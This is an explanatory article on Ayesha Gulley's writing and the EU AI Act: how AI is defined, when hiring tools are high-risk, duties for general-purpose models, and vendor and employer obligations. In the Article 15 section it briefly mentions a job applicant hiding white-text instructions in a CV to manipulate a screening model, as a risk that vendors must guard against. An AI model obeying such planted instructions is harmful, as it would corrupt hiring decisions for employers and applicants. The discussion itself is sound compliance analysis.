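# Ayesha Gulley on the EU AI Act and its rules for high-risk systems

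## Gulley's writing and the law it explains

Ayesha Gulley is a policy researcher at Holistic AI, a company that sells software and audits for governing artificial intelligence (AI). The company lists her as a Policy Product Manager who works on AI regulation, fairness and responsible practices. She previously advised policymakers on encryption at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. She has a bachelor's degree in law from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a master's in technology policy from University College London.

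Much of Gulley's writing explains new laws to the businesses that have to follow them. The broadest of these laws is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) called it the first comprehensive legislation on AI. It covers AI systems on the EU market in almost every industry, from spam filters to tools that rank job applicants, and has stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm.

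### Her articles and her employer's interest

Gulley has 25 articles, according to her profile on Holistic AI's tracker of AI laws, and two of them deal directly with the Act. *Lost in Transl(A)t(I)on* (Gulley and Hilliard, February 2024) compares the Act's definition of AI with those of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the UK's data protection regulator, a Canadian bill and proposed Californian employment rules. Airlie Hilliard, a senior researcher at Holistic AI, is Gulley's most frequent co-author. The second article, Holistic AI's *What Considerations Have Been Made for SMEs Under the EU AI Act?*, covers small and medium-sized enterprises. It is on Gulley's contributor list, but the company's own page for it has no byline or date. It predates the Act's adoption, so its article numbers are those of a draft. The "Article 55" it cites concerns help for small companies,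 while Article 55 of the final Act concerns the most powerful AI models.

Her writing on hiring tools is mostly about American law. *A Comparison of NYC and New Jersey's Bias Audit Mandates* (Hilliard, Kachra and Gulley, 2023) discusses local rules that require checks of such tools for bias. *Bias audit laws*, a journal article published in September 2024 by Hilliard, Gulley, Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, examines how well such laws prevent bias.

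Gulley has also written for OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, with a notice that the views are the authors' own. In May 2023 she, Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra, Hilliard and Imani Wilson used the site to urge businesses to adopt a risk management framework. *The argument for holistic AI audits* (Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley, 2023), published there that December, makes the case for auditing both a system's results and the procedures around it. It discusses New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but not the AI Act.

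The most recent OECD.AI post, *A Socio-technical approach to AI literacy* (Gulley and Hilliard, 20 November 2025), describes two common kinds of workplace training, one in programming and machine learning and one in ethics and social effects, and argues that staff need both. Gulley and Hilliard point out that the same tool can help workers at one firm and displace them at another, depending on what managers decide. Their framework has four parts: understanding how AI works, evaluating its output critically, using it responsibly, and keeping human judgment at the centre. Their evidence mainly concerns demand for AI skills. For instance, 81% of 1,000 hiring managers in a Resume Genius survey called AI-related skills a hiring priority. This demand is a reason to train people, but it does not show that this way of training them works better than another.

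Gulley and Hilliard do not name the AI Act in that post, although its Article 4 had required companies to address their staff's AI literacy since February 2025. A 2026 amendment reworded the duty, so that companies must take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The policy think tank interface reads the new wording as requiring organisations to connect training to how their people use AI. That reading fits the post's emphasis on context fairly well. A compliance officer would need another source to learn how much training is enough.

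Gulley has no known signed pieces from 2021 or 2022, and none on general-purpose AI models or specifically on the Act's employment rules. Her colleague Siddhant Chatterjee alone signed the company's August 2023 article on the large models behind chatbots, *Regulating Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023). Chatterjee and Hilliard wrote the company's report on the European Parliament's vote of June 2023. An earlier article for OECD.AI, which touched on the progress of the proposed Act, was by the "Holistic AI team" and Stephan Ledain of the consultancy RHR International (Holistic AI, 2022).

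All of these authors worked for Holistic AI, which sells a governance platform, AI audits, a New York City bias audit and a product for "EU AI Act Readiness". On its sales page, *Ready for the EU AI Act?*, the company quotes fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover and asks readers whether they will act in time. The article on small companies ends with advice to start early and an invitation to schedule a call with Holistic AI's compliance team.

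This interest gives readers more reason to question the company's advice than its explanations, which anyone can check against the published law. The company tells readers that compliance is costly and that they should begin soon, and three of its staff conclude that the best audits are the more extensive ones. Because the company stands to earn more if readers follow this advice, these claims need support from people who do not sell audits.

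### How the Act works

The Act applies the pattern of EU product-safety law to AI. Under that pattern, a product such as a toy or a lift has to meet certain requirements before anyone may sell it in the EU. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, trace this approach to the Act's legal basis, which is mainly the EU's power to harmonise the rules of its single market. Civil society groups and some academics objected that a product-safety law would give too little attention to fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, and Parliament tried to shift the text in their direction during 2023. Gstrein and his co-authors describe the result as a hybrid, in which most provisions still concern product safety and standards but the outright bans extend to non-discrimination, data protection and even criminal procedure. Much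 of the protection for a rejected job applicant is therefore indirect, through duties on the company that made the screening tool and on the employer that used it.

How strict the duties are depends on the risk.

| Tier | Legal consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | No one may sell the system or use it in this way in the EU | Social scoring, where people suffer unrelated or disproportionate disadvantages because of their social behaviour |
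| High-risk | Sale and use are lawful only if the system meets detailed requirements | A tool that screens job applications |
| Transparency | People must be told that they are dealing with AI or its output | A customer-service chatbot |
| Minimal | No specific duties beyond general AI literacy | A spam filter |

Gstrein and his co-authors count four tiers, as the table does. Holistic AI's unsigned guide, *What is the EU AI Act?*, counts three and treats transparency as an extra layer that can apply on top of the others. The guide's version is more exact, because a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants can be high-risk and also subject to the rule that applicants must be told they are talking to a machine.

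The list of prohibitions has grown since 2024. Since 2 December 2026, it has included AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. Or it may fall within Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026), by lawyers at Morgan Lewis, confirms that certain HR systems remain high-risk, although the EU has postponed the duties that come with that status.

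The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training and test data, write technical documentation, and build the system to record events automatically. The maker must also give users enough information to understand the system, make sure people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Before the system is sold or used, the maker must show in a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements.

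Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system in their work. For a résumé screener, the software vendor is normally the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a screener for its own recruitment is both. Providers face the most detailed requirements, but EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber in New York, reminds American employers that deployers have direct obligations too. The Act can also apply to companies based outside Europe, such as a US firm that uses a screener to rank or filter candidates in the EU.

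The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes. It also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, as long as the system is not tested in real-world conditions. Free and open-source components are partly exempt, unless they form part of a high-risk system.

### From proposal to law

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, then had to agree on the proposal. The Council settled its negotiating position, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022. Chatterjee and Hilliard (2023), in *EU AI Act Text Passed by Majority Vote ahead of Trilogues*, give the year as 2023, evidently by mistake, since they were writing in June of that year.

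Parliament took longer to agree on its position. Its committees for the internal market and for civil liberties backed a compromise text on 11 May 2023, and the full chamber endorsed it on 14 June. Medtech Insight's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote* reported 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. The vote set the position that Parliament's negotiators took into the trilogues, the closed meetings in which Parliament, Council and Commission work out a common text. It did not make the Act law, although some headlines suggested that it had.

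The trilogues ended in a political deal on 8 December 2023, after a final session of some 36 hours. National representatives approved the text on 2 February 2024, one day after Gulley and Hilliard published their comparison of definitions. Parliament voted for it on 13 March by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. Most of its duties were due to start later, in stages.

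### Rules for general-purpose models

The hardest part of those negotiations concerned foundation models, the usual name at the time for large models on which others build products. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what they were for. That works for a résumé screener, but a large language model can draft letters, write code and summarise résumés, so it has no single purpose by which to judge its risk. Genna (2024) writes in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that the proposal did not precisely address these models.

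OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first draft of the Act to take full account of this change. It defined foundation models and general-purpose AI systems and placed duties on their developers. Parliament's reasoning was that a fault is easiest to correct where the model is developed. If a model handles some languages or groups badly, every product built on it may inherit the problem, and a company that buys access to the model may be unable to see the cause. Parliament therefore wanted developers to test and document their models early, whatever anyone later used them for.

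In autumn 2023 Germany, France and Italy resisted, proposing to exempt foundation models from the Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thought they wanted to protect European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. In *Protect the EU AI Act* it disputed one argument for the exemption, that EU law regulates finished products and never the models inside them. The institute replied that companies such as OpenAI already charge for access to their models. This is a strong reply, because once a developer sells a model to other businesses, the model is itself a product, and its buyers depend on information that only the developer has.

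In a November 2023 summary, Holistic AI warned that negotiators might drop the most contested provisions and leave them to a future AI Office or to technical standards. This was about half right, since the duties went into the Act but much of the detail on how to meet them is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025.

The final text no longer mentions foundation models as a category. It speaks of general-purpose AI models, which display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. Since 2 August 2025 anyone who provides such a model has had four basic duties under Article 53:

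- to draw up technical documentation;
- to give information to companies that build on the model;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

These duties apply in addition to those for high-risk systems. If a vendor builds a résumé screener on another company's language model, the model's developer must give the vendor information about the model, and the vendor must meet the high-risk requirements for the screener. An employer that uses the screener on applicants has a deployer's duties.

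A second set of duties applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and keep the models secure against attack.

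The threshold stands in for capability, which is harder to measure. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, but the presumption does not cover a model that reaches the same abilities with less computation.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

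## What counts as AI, and when a hiring tool is high-risk

In practice, hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system and its intended use is listed in Annex III without qualifying for an exception. Gulley and Hilliard wrote about the definition in *Lost in Transl(A)t(I)on*, before the European Commission had issued guidance on either condition.

### Gulley and Hilliard's comparison

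Gulley and Hilliard analyse 18 definitions of AI under four headings: the system's outputs, the role of humans, autonomy and the type of technology. Five of these show how much the definitions differ.

| Definition | Outputs | Role of humans | Autonomy | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner's Office, 2020 | None named | None stated | Fully automated, or with a human in the loop | Algorithm-based technologies |
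| OECD, November 2023 | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | None stated | Varies, as does adaptiveness | Machine-based system |
| AI Act, text of February 2024 | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | None stated | Varies, and the system may adapt | Machine-based system |
| Canada's proposed AI and Data Act | Content, decisions, recommendations, predictions | Human activities supply the data | Full or partial | Genetic algorithm, neural network, machine learning or another technique |
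| California's proposed employment rules | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | People set the objectives | Not mentioned | Machine learning only |

Gulley and Hilliard found most agreement on outputs and least on technology. The disagreement affects which systems a law covers. California's proposal, for example, would have excluded software that reasons from rules written by experts. They also noted that an earlier Californian draft was circular because it defined AI as machine learning and machine learning as an application of AI.

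Their other conclusions are less reliable. They write that it is generally accepted that people have a role in setting a system's objectives, but the newest OECD and EU definitions in their own table no longer mention people. They also suggest that the Act covers only partly autonomous systems. That fits the Council's draft, which referred to "elements of autonomy", but not the later text, which allows for varying levels of autonomy. They date the Council's draft to December 2023, which is a year too late. The company updated the article on 21 August 2024, three weeks after the Act entered into force, but the article still describes the Act as a proposal.

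Gulley and Hilliard saw signs that lawmakers were converging on the OECD's wording, and later research supports them. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most regulatory and standards definitions derive from the OECD's. They also found that this wording leaves the boundary between an AI model and an AI system unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other parts, such as an interface. The boundary matters in the EU because the Act gives model providers and system providers different duties.

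### How the EU's definition changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex. These included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical approaches, so the definition could have covered quite ordinary software. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, called the definition particularly broad.

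The Council's draft of December 2022 kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches but dropped statistical ones. It also added that an AI system "infers" how to achieve its objectives. Parliament's 2023 text named no techniques and moved closer to the OECD's definition.

The final Article 3(1) combines these changes. An AI system is machine-based, operates with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The techniques now appear only in recital 12, in the Act's preamble, which lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as ways to enable a system to infer.

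Gulley and Hilliard worried that the reference to adaptiveness could limit the Act to systems that learn constantly, and exclude those that a vendor updates from time to time. Under that reading, a vendor could have trained a ranking model once, frozen it and avoided the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), however, the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a frozen model can still be an AI system.

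The guidelines exclude four kinds of software:

- basic data processing, such as an ordinary spreadsheet, a database filter or a sales dashboard;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules;
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's;
- systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation.

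The exclusion for optimisation is confusing because the European Commission gives "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples of established methods. Logistic regression uses past cases to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an employer will invite an applicant to interview. If the exclusion covered regression itself, a vendor could fit such a model to past hiring decisions, use it to rank applicants and stay outside the Act.

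A narrower reading is more convincing. The Commission's examples are models that speed up weather simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth, and it explains that their adjustments improve computational performance without changing how the system makes decisions. A hiring model learns from data which applicants to prefer, which is machine learning in the sense of recital 12. Vendors could still use the wording to argue for a broader reading. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

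### Which workplace tools are on the list

Annex III, point 4, has two parts. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular to target job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems intended for:

- decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, or promotion or termination;
- the allocation of tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits;
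- the monitoring and evaluation of workers' performance and behaviour.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed official interpretation of these words. In *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the software vendor Secure Privacy reports that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The May draft was still the latest known version in early December. Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, it is not binding.

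The European Commission interprets recruitment broadly, as beginning when an employer or agency looks for potential applicants, even before any formal procedure. A tool that searches professional networking sites for candidates therefore falls under point 4(a). An advertising tool is usually covered if it chooses which people see a vacancy, but not if it only chooses a relevant website that anyone can visit. Tools that jobseekers use to improve their own CVs are not covered, because the employer does not control them. The list also covers freelancers and people who find work through online platforms.

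The Commission applies point 4(b) according to a decision's effect, whatever the decision is called. In one of its examples, a tutoring platform suspends teachers for a month if their scores stay below four out of five for three weeks, and closes their accounts if low ratings persist. The Commission treats this as termination, although nobody formally dismisses the teacher. Minor matters such as desk allocation and travel booking fall outside point 4(b). So does a tool that gives performance feedback only to the worker, provided it is not designed to push the worker to produce more.

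Whether a hiring tool is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the European Commission determines from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. An employer cannot remove a tool from the high-risk list by having a manager approve its output. A recruiter who is free to ignore a ranking may still rely on it, especially with hundreds of applications to read.

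Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers a system that infers from call-centre workers' voices whether they are bored or angry, whatever safeguards the employer adds. A system that rates those workers by the number of calls they resolve is high-risk but not banned, and its provider can sell it lawfully by meeting the requirements. Where the medical or safety exception applies, the European Commission treats an emotion recognition system as high-risk under the biometrics heading of Annex III.

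### From automatic listing to exceptions

In the 2021 proposal, every system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, which some member states thought too broad. Zahra Yusifli, a doctoral researcher at the University of Luxembourg, describes the debate that followed in *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Yusifli writes that in June 2022 the Czech government, which was about to chair the Council, circulated a paper with several options. Under one, a system that made decisions automatically would always be high-risk, while a system that only advised people would be high-risk if its output could cause serious harm.

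Parliament's 2023 text instead treated a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers who thought their system posed no such risk would notify the authorities. Human rights groups objected that companies would in effect classify their own products and those willing to cut corners would gain an advantage.

The final Article 6(3) still lets providers decide for themselves whether a listed system is exempt, but only if it meets at least one of four conditions.

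| Condition | Example of an exempt tool |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | It checks a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register |
| It improves the result of completed human work | It polishes a promotion report after the manager has made the decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review | It looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring |
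| It performs a preparatory task | It compiles attendance records that staff entered themselves |

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The Act takes this definition from the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

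In hiring, the profiling rule matters more than the four conditions, because a tool that separates promising applicants from weak ones is evaluating them. The exceptions are therefore mostly useful for administrative tools. The rule can also protect recruiters, because a tool that looks for unusual hiring decisions loses its exemption if it evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics.

A provider that claims an exception must document its reasons before it sells the system or puts it into use, and must register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

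### Four tools

Suppose a recruiter uses a spreadsheet that gives applicants five points for a relevant degree and three for each year of experience. An applicant with the degree and four years' experience scores 17. People set all the rules, so the spreadsheet is basic data processing, not an AI system. It therefore isn't high-risk, even though it ranks applicants and may discriminate against some of them. If a vendor instead calculated the weights from data on past hires, the spreadsheet would probably be part of an AI system, even though it would look the same to the recruiter.

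The boundary is less clear for complicated rules. The European Commission counts expert systems as AI. These systems draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded. A program that combined hundreds of rules from recruiters to make a recommendation might therefore qualify, even if it learned nothing from data.

**A ranking model trained on past hires** is the easiest case. It learns from examples, evaluates candidates, and profiles them. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a close match, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or historical hiring data and produces a list such as the "top 5 candidates". The tool is still high-risk if the recruiter is free to override the list. A vendor's best argument would be that its model was only a regression, which is a weak argument.

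**A language model that summarises CVs** is an AI system, but its classification depends on how the provider describes it and what the summaries contain. A vendor that sells it for recruitment clearly intends a listed use. With a general chatbot, the European Commission looks at all the provider's materials. If they present the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the product. An employer that uses a chatbot as a screening tool against the provider's stated purpose may take on the provider's duties.

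The draft's employment examples don't include a CV summariser. The closest is an exempt tool that organises information from CVs in a searchable database. The European Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the exception for preparatory tasks, so its reasoning is hard to apply to other tools. A summariser that copies the same facts from every CV, such as qualifications and dates of employment, has a good case for an exception. Adding a comment such as "strong fit for this role" would rule out an exception, because the tool would then be evaluating the applicant.

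Most language models fall somewhere between the two, as they write free text that includes some details and omits others. If a summary leaves out an applicant's voluntary work and the recruiter reads nothing else, the model has influenced the decision. Since the Commission wants the exceptions interpreted narrowly, a cautious provider would treat a free-text summariser as high-risk.

Whether a shift scheduler is high-risk depends mostly on the data it uses. In one of the draft's examples, a retailer's scheduler considers punctuality, customer ratings and how often workers decline shifts, and gives the most important shifts to those who score best. It is high-risk, and no exception applies, because it evaluates workers and affects their pay. The European Commission does not treat a system as high-risk if it allocates tasks only by neutral criteria, such as stated availability or possession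 of a forklift permit.

The draft does not resolve whether a scheduler that uses only availability is high-risk if it regularly cuts one worker's hours. It might be, under another part of point 4(b), because the Commission counts working-time arrangements among the terms of a job and treats a significant change to someone's regular hours as a decision about those terms. A scheduler that only applies fixed rules may not be an AI system at all, though this is also uncertain, because the guidelines on the definition exclude classical heuristics but include some search and optimisation methods.

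### Yusifli's objection

Yusifli thinks that even correct classification may do little for workers. The Act's product-safety approach protects them mostly indirectly and gives them little say in which systems their employer chooses. Yusifli writes that employers often present a new system to staff as already decided. Drawing on the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, Yusifli adds that product-safety law requires a product to meet a minimum standard, while fundamental rights call for as much protection as possible.

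More specifically, Yusifli worries that employers rarely use one large hiring system. They may use separate tools to write the job description, find candidates, scan CVs and conduct first interviews. Each tool may seem to perform only a narrow task, but together they largely determine who gets the job. Vendors might also disguise profiling, for example by calling it text analysis when a tool infers communication skills from an applicant's writing style.

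The European Commission's later draft resolves much of this. The Commission assesses several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Exceptions for the individual parts then no longer apply. Under the draft, whether a tool is profiling someone depends on whether it evaluates them, so relabelling the analysis of writing style would not help the vendor.

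An employer may buy the tools from different vendors, who each classify their own product and may not know about the others. The Commission has not explained in the draft who must assess such a combination, but it is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

Yusifli concedes that large-scale misclassification is unlikely, partly because an exempt system must pose no significant risk, have no material influence on the decision and do no profiling. The Commission's test is less demanding in one respect, because a provider whose system meets one of the four conditions and avoids profiling need not assess the risk of harm separately. This makes the profiling rule the main safeguard against misuse of the exceptions.

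The best reply to the wider objection is that the Act was never meant to be workers' only protection. Article 2(11) allows the EU and its member states to keep or adopt laws, and to encourage or allow collective agreements, that are more favourable to workers. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and the Platform Work Directive adds rules for people who work through apps. Product rules also require a vendor to test a system before any employer can use it, which labour law usually does not.

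This reply shows that the Act leaves room for stronger protection, but not that workers have it. In Yusifli's example of working time, a scheduling system can stay within the legal limit on hours and still make each hour more intense by removing the pauses between tasks. The Platform Work Directive does not help a warehouse employee in that position, who has to rely on national labour law and, if there is one, a union.

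## Conformity assessment, employers' duties and independent audits

Under the AI Act, the vendor of a high-risk hiring tool assesses the tool itself and takes responsibility for the result, and no outside body has to examine the tool before it is sold. The employer that uses the tool has separate, lighter duties. The combined audits that Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley proposed in 2023 would add an independent check.

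A hypothetical hiring tool can show how the duties fit together. It reads CVs, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters a ranked list. The vendor trained it on five years of its customers' hiring decisions, and an employer wants to use it to recruit warehouse supervisors. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the changes that the EU made in July 2026. Under the amended Act, the high-risk duties will apply to stand-alone tools like this one from 2 December 2027.

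### What the vendor has to build

Article 9 requires the vendor to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the tool is in use, whether they arise from normal use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, the CV ranker may have learned a past preference for male supervisors, or a busy recruiter may reject everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs. The vendor has to reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give employers the information they need. It must choose its metrics and thresholds before it tests the tool. The Act does not set an acceptable gap between the scores of men and women, so the vendor has to choose one and be ready to defend it to the authorities.

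Under Article 10, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Records of office recruitment in Denmark, for example, may be a poor basis for ranking warehouse supervisors in Spain. The vendor must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on them. Hilliard and colleagues describe a screening tool that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon noticed this before it used the tool, and an Article 10 check should catch such a fault at the same stage.

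To test for ethnic bias, the vendor needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects. Article 4a, which replaced Article 10(5) in July 2026, allows a provider to use such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. The vendor must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also extended this legal basis. Employers can now rely on it too, but have no duty to.

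Article 11 requires technical documentation before the tool goes on sale. It must explain the tool's logic, what it is designed to optimise, where the data came from and how the vendor tested for discriminatory effects. The responsible staff must date and sign the test reports. Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically. The Act does not list what a hiring tool must record, but a useful log would show which version of the model scored each application. If scores for one group fell after an update, the vendor could trace the cause.

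The vendor must also give employers clear instructions under Article 13, including the tool's purpose, its expected accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. If the ranker is less reliable for people with foreign degrees, the employer should learn this from the instructions. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Recruiters must be able to interpret a score, ignore it and stop the tool, and they should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An interface that showed only the ten highest-scoring candidates would make it hard for recruiters to disagree with the ranking.

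Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The vendor has to guard against manipulation, such as an applicant hiding an instruction to the model in white text on a white page. If the tool keeps learning from the people it helped to select, the vendor must also limit the risk that an early bias reinforces itself. Accuracy is harder to judge, because a high figure for a model trained on past decisions may only mean that it agrees with earlier recruiters, who may have chosen badly. The vendor must publish the tool's accuracy metrics in the instructions, but the Act does not require the tool to predict job performance.

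### How the vendor approves its own tool

Article 17 concerns the vendor's organisation. The vendor needs a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures that covers design, testing, data management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. The conformity assessment then follows a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. The vendor checks that:

- its quality management system complies with Article 17;
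- the technical documentation shows that the tool meets the requirements described above;
- its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, under its sole responsibility, and keeps it for ten years. It adds a CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, which can be digital for software. It registers itself and the tool in an EU database and uploads the declaration and the instructions for use. The entries for hiring tools are public, so a union or a rejected applicant can read them.

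A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the vendor planned and documented quarterly retraining from the start, an update within that plan is not a substantial modification. Adding an unplanned feature that scores video interviews probably would be. Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, add that a vendor may separately need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR if it decides why and how the tool processes personal data.

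An unsigned 2023 post by the company Holistic AI, *Conformity Assessments in the EU AI Act*, gives a different account of who performs the assessment. According to the post, any provider of a high-risk system can do the assessment itself if it fully follows harmonised standards, and otherwise needs a notified body, an officially designated outside assessor. Article 43 applies that rule only to the biometric systems in Annex III.

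| System in Annex III | Provider fully applies harmonised standards | Provider does not, or none exist |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (point 1) | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Notified body |
| Employment and the other areas (points 2 to 8) | Internal control | Internal control |

The post also treats biometric systems as an exception that always needs an outside assessor, although Article 43 lets their providers choose self-assessment if they follow the standards. Later changes to the law do not explain the main error, because the Commission's 2021 proposal already assigned employment tools to internal control. The post itself quotes a draft recital that makes self-assessment the general rule. A vendor that followed the post's summary could spend time and money looking for a notified body that the Act does not require.

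### Standards and the limits of self-assessment

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. If the CV ranker follows one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, described them as still pending. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), one aim of postponing the high-risk duties was to have the necessary standards in place.

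Without standards, the vendor still uses internal control, but it must decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data or an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, and describe its solutions in the technical documentation. If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead. Neither standards nor common specifications are likely to settle every question, since it is disputed whether engineers can turn a right such as non-discrimination into a technical requirement at all.

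Jacobs and colleagues doubt that internal control is enough, because it involves no third party and requires the vendor to assess its quality management only once. A notified body would examine the data and return for periodic audits, and it could also run its own tests. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or is opaque, because its behaviour may change or surprise its maker. How the vendor responds to such changes matters more, and an assessor can only observe that over time.

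This is a good argument for continued checks, but it is less clear that a notified body has to make them. The vendor must already monitor the tool after sale, update its risk management and correct faults, and the authorities can demand its documentation. However, an outsider may never check the tool unless somebody complains. Jacobs and colleagues work for the German Accreditation Body, which assesses the competence of certifiers, so they too have a professional stake in outside assessment.

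Most of their criticism concerns AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The July 2026 amendments addressed part of it by requiring a quality management assessment for those products too. Hiring tools remained subject to internal control.

### What the employer has to do

The employer's main duties are in Article 26. The employer must use the ranker according to the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior assistant who is not allowed to change the shortlist would not qualify. The employer must also monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months.

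If the employer has reason to think that the tool endangers applicants' rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the ranker could therefore be a serious incident.

Hunton's *The Impact of the EU AI Act on Human Resources Activities*, a law firm's summary for employers, says that an employer with control over input data must make sure the training data is representative. Article 26 refers only to the input data, which for the ranker means the CVs and job description that the employer supplies. The difference matters because an employer usually cannot inspect the vendor's training data.

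Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Hunton adds that employers must explain how the system works. Article 26 itself doesn't require this, but the GDPR may. Applicants can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Before using such a system on existing staff, for example to choose whom to promote, an employer must inform them and their representatives. The Act does not give staff a veto, but national law may give a works council a stronger role.

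Article 25 can turn the employer into a provider, with all the duties that the vendor would otherwise have. This happens if the employer:

- puts its own name or trademark on the ranker;
- substantially modifies it, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for example by making a general chatbot rank applicants.

Retraining the ranker on the employer's own past hires could be a substantial modification if the vendor had not planned for it. The original vendor must then share documentation and give reasonable technical help, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

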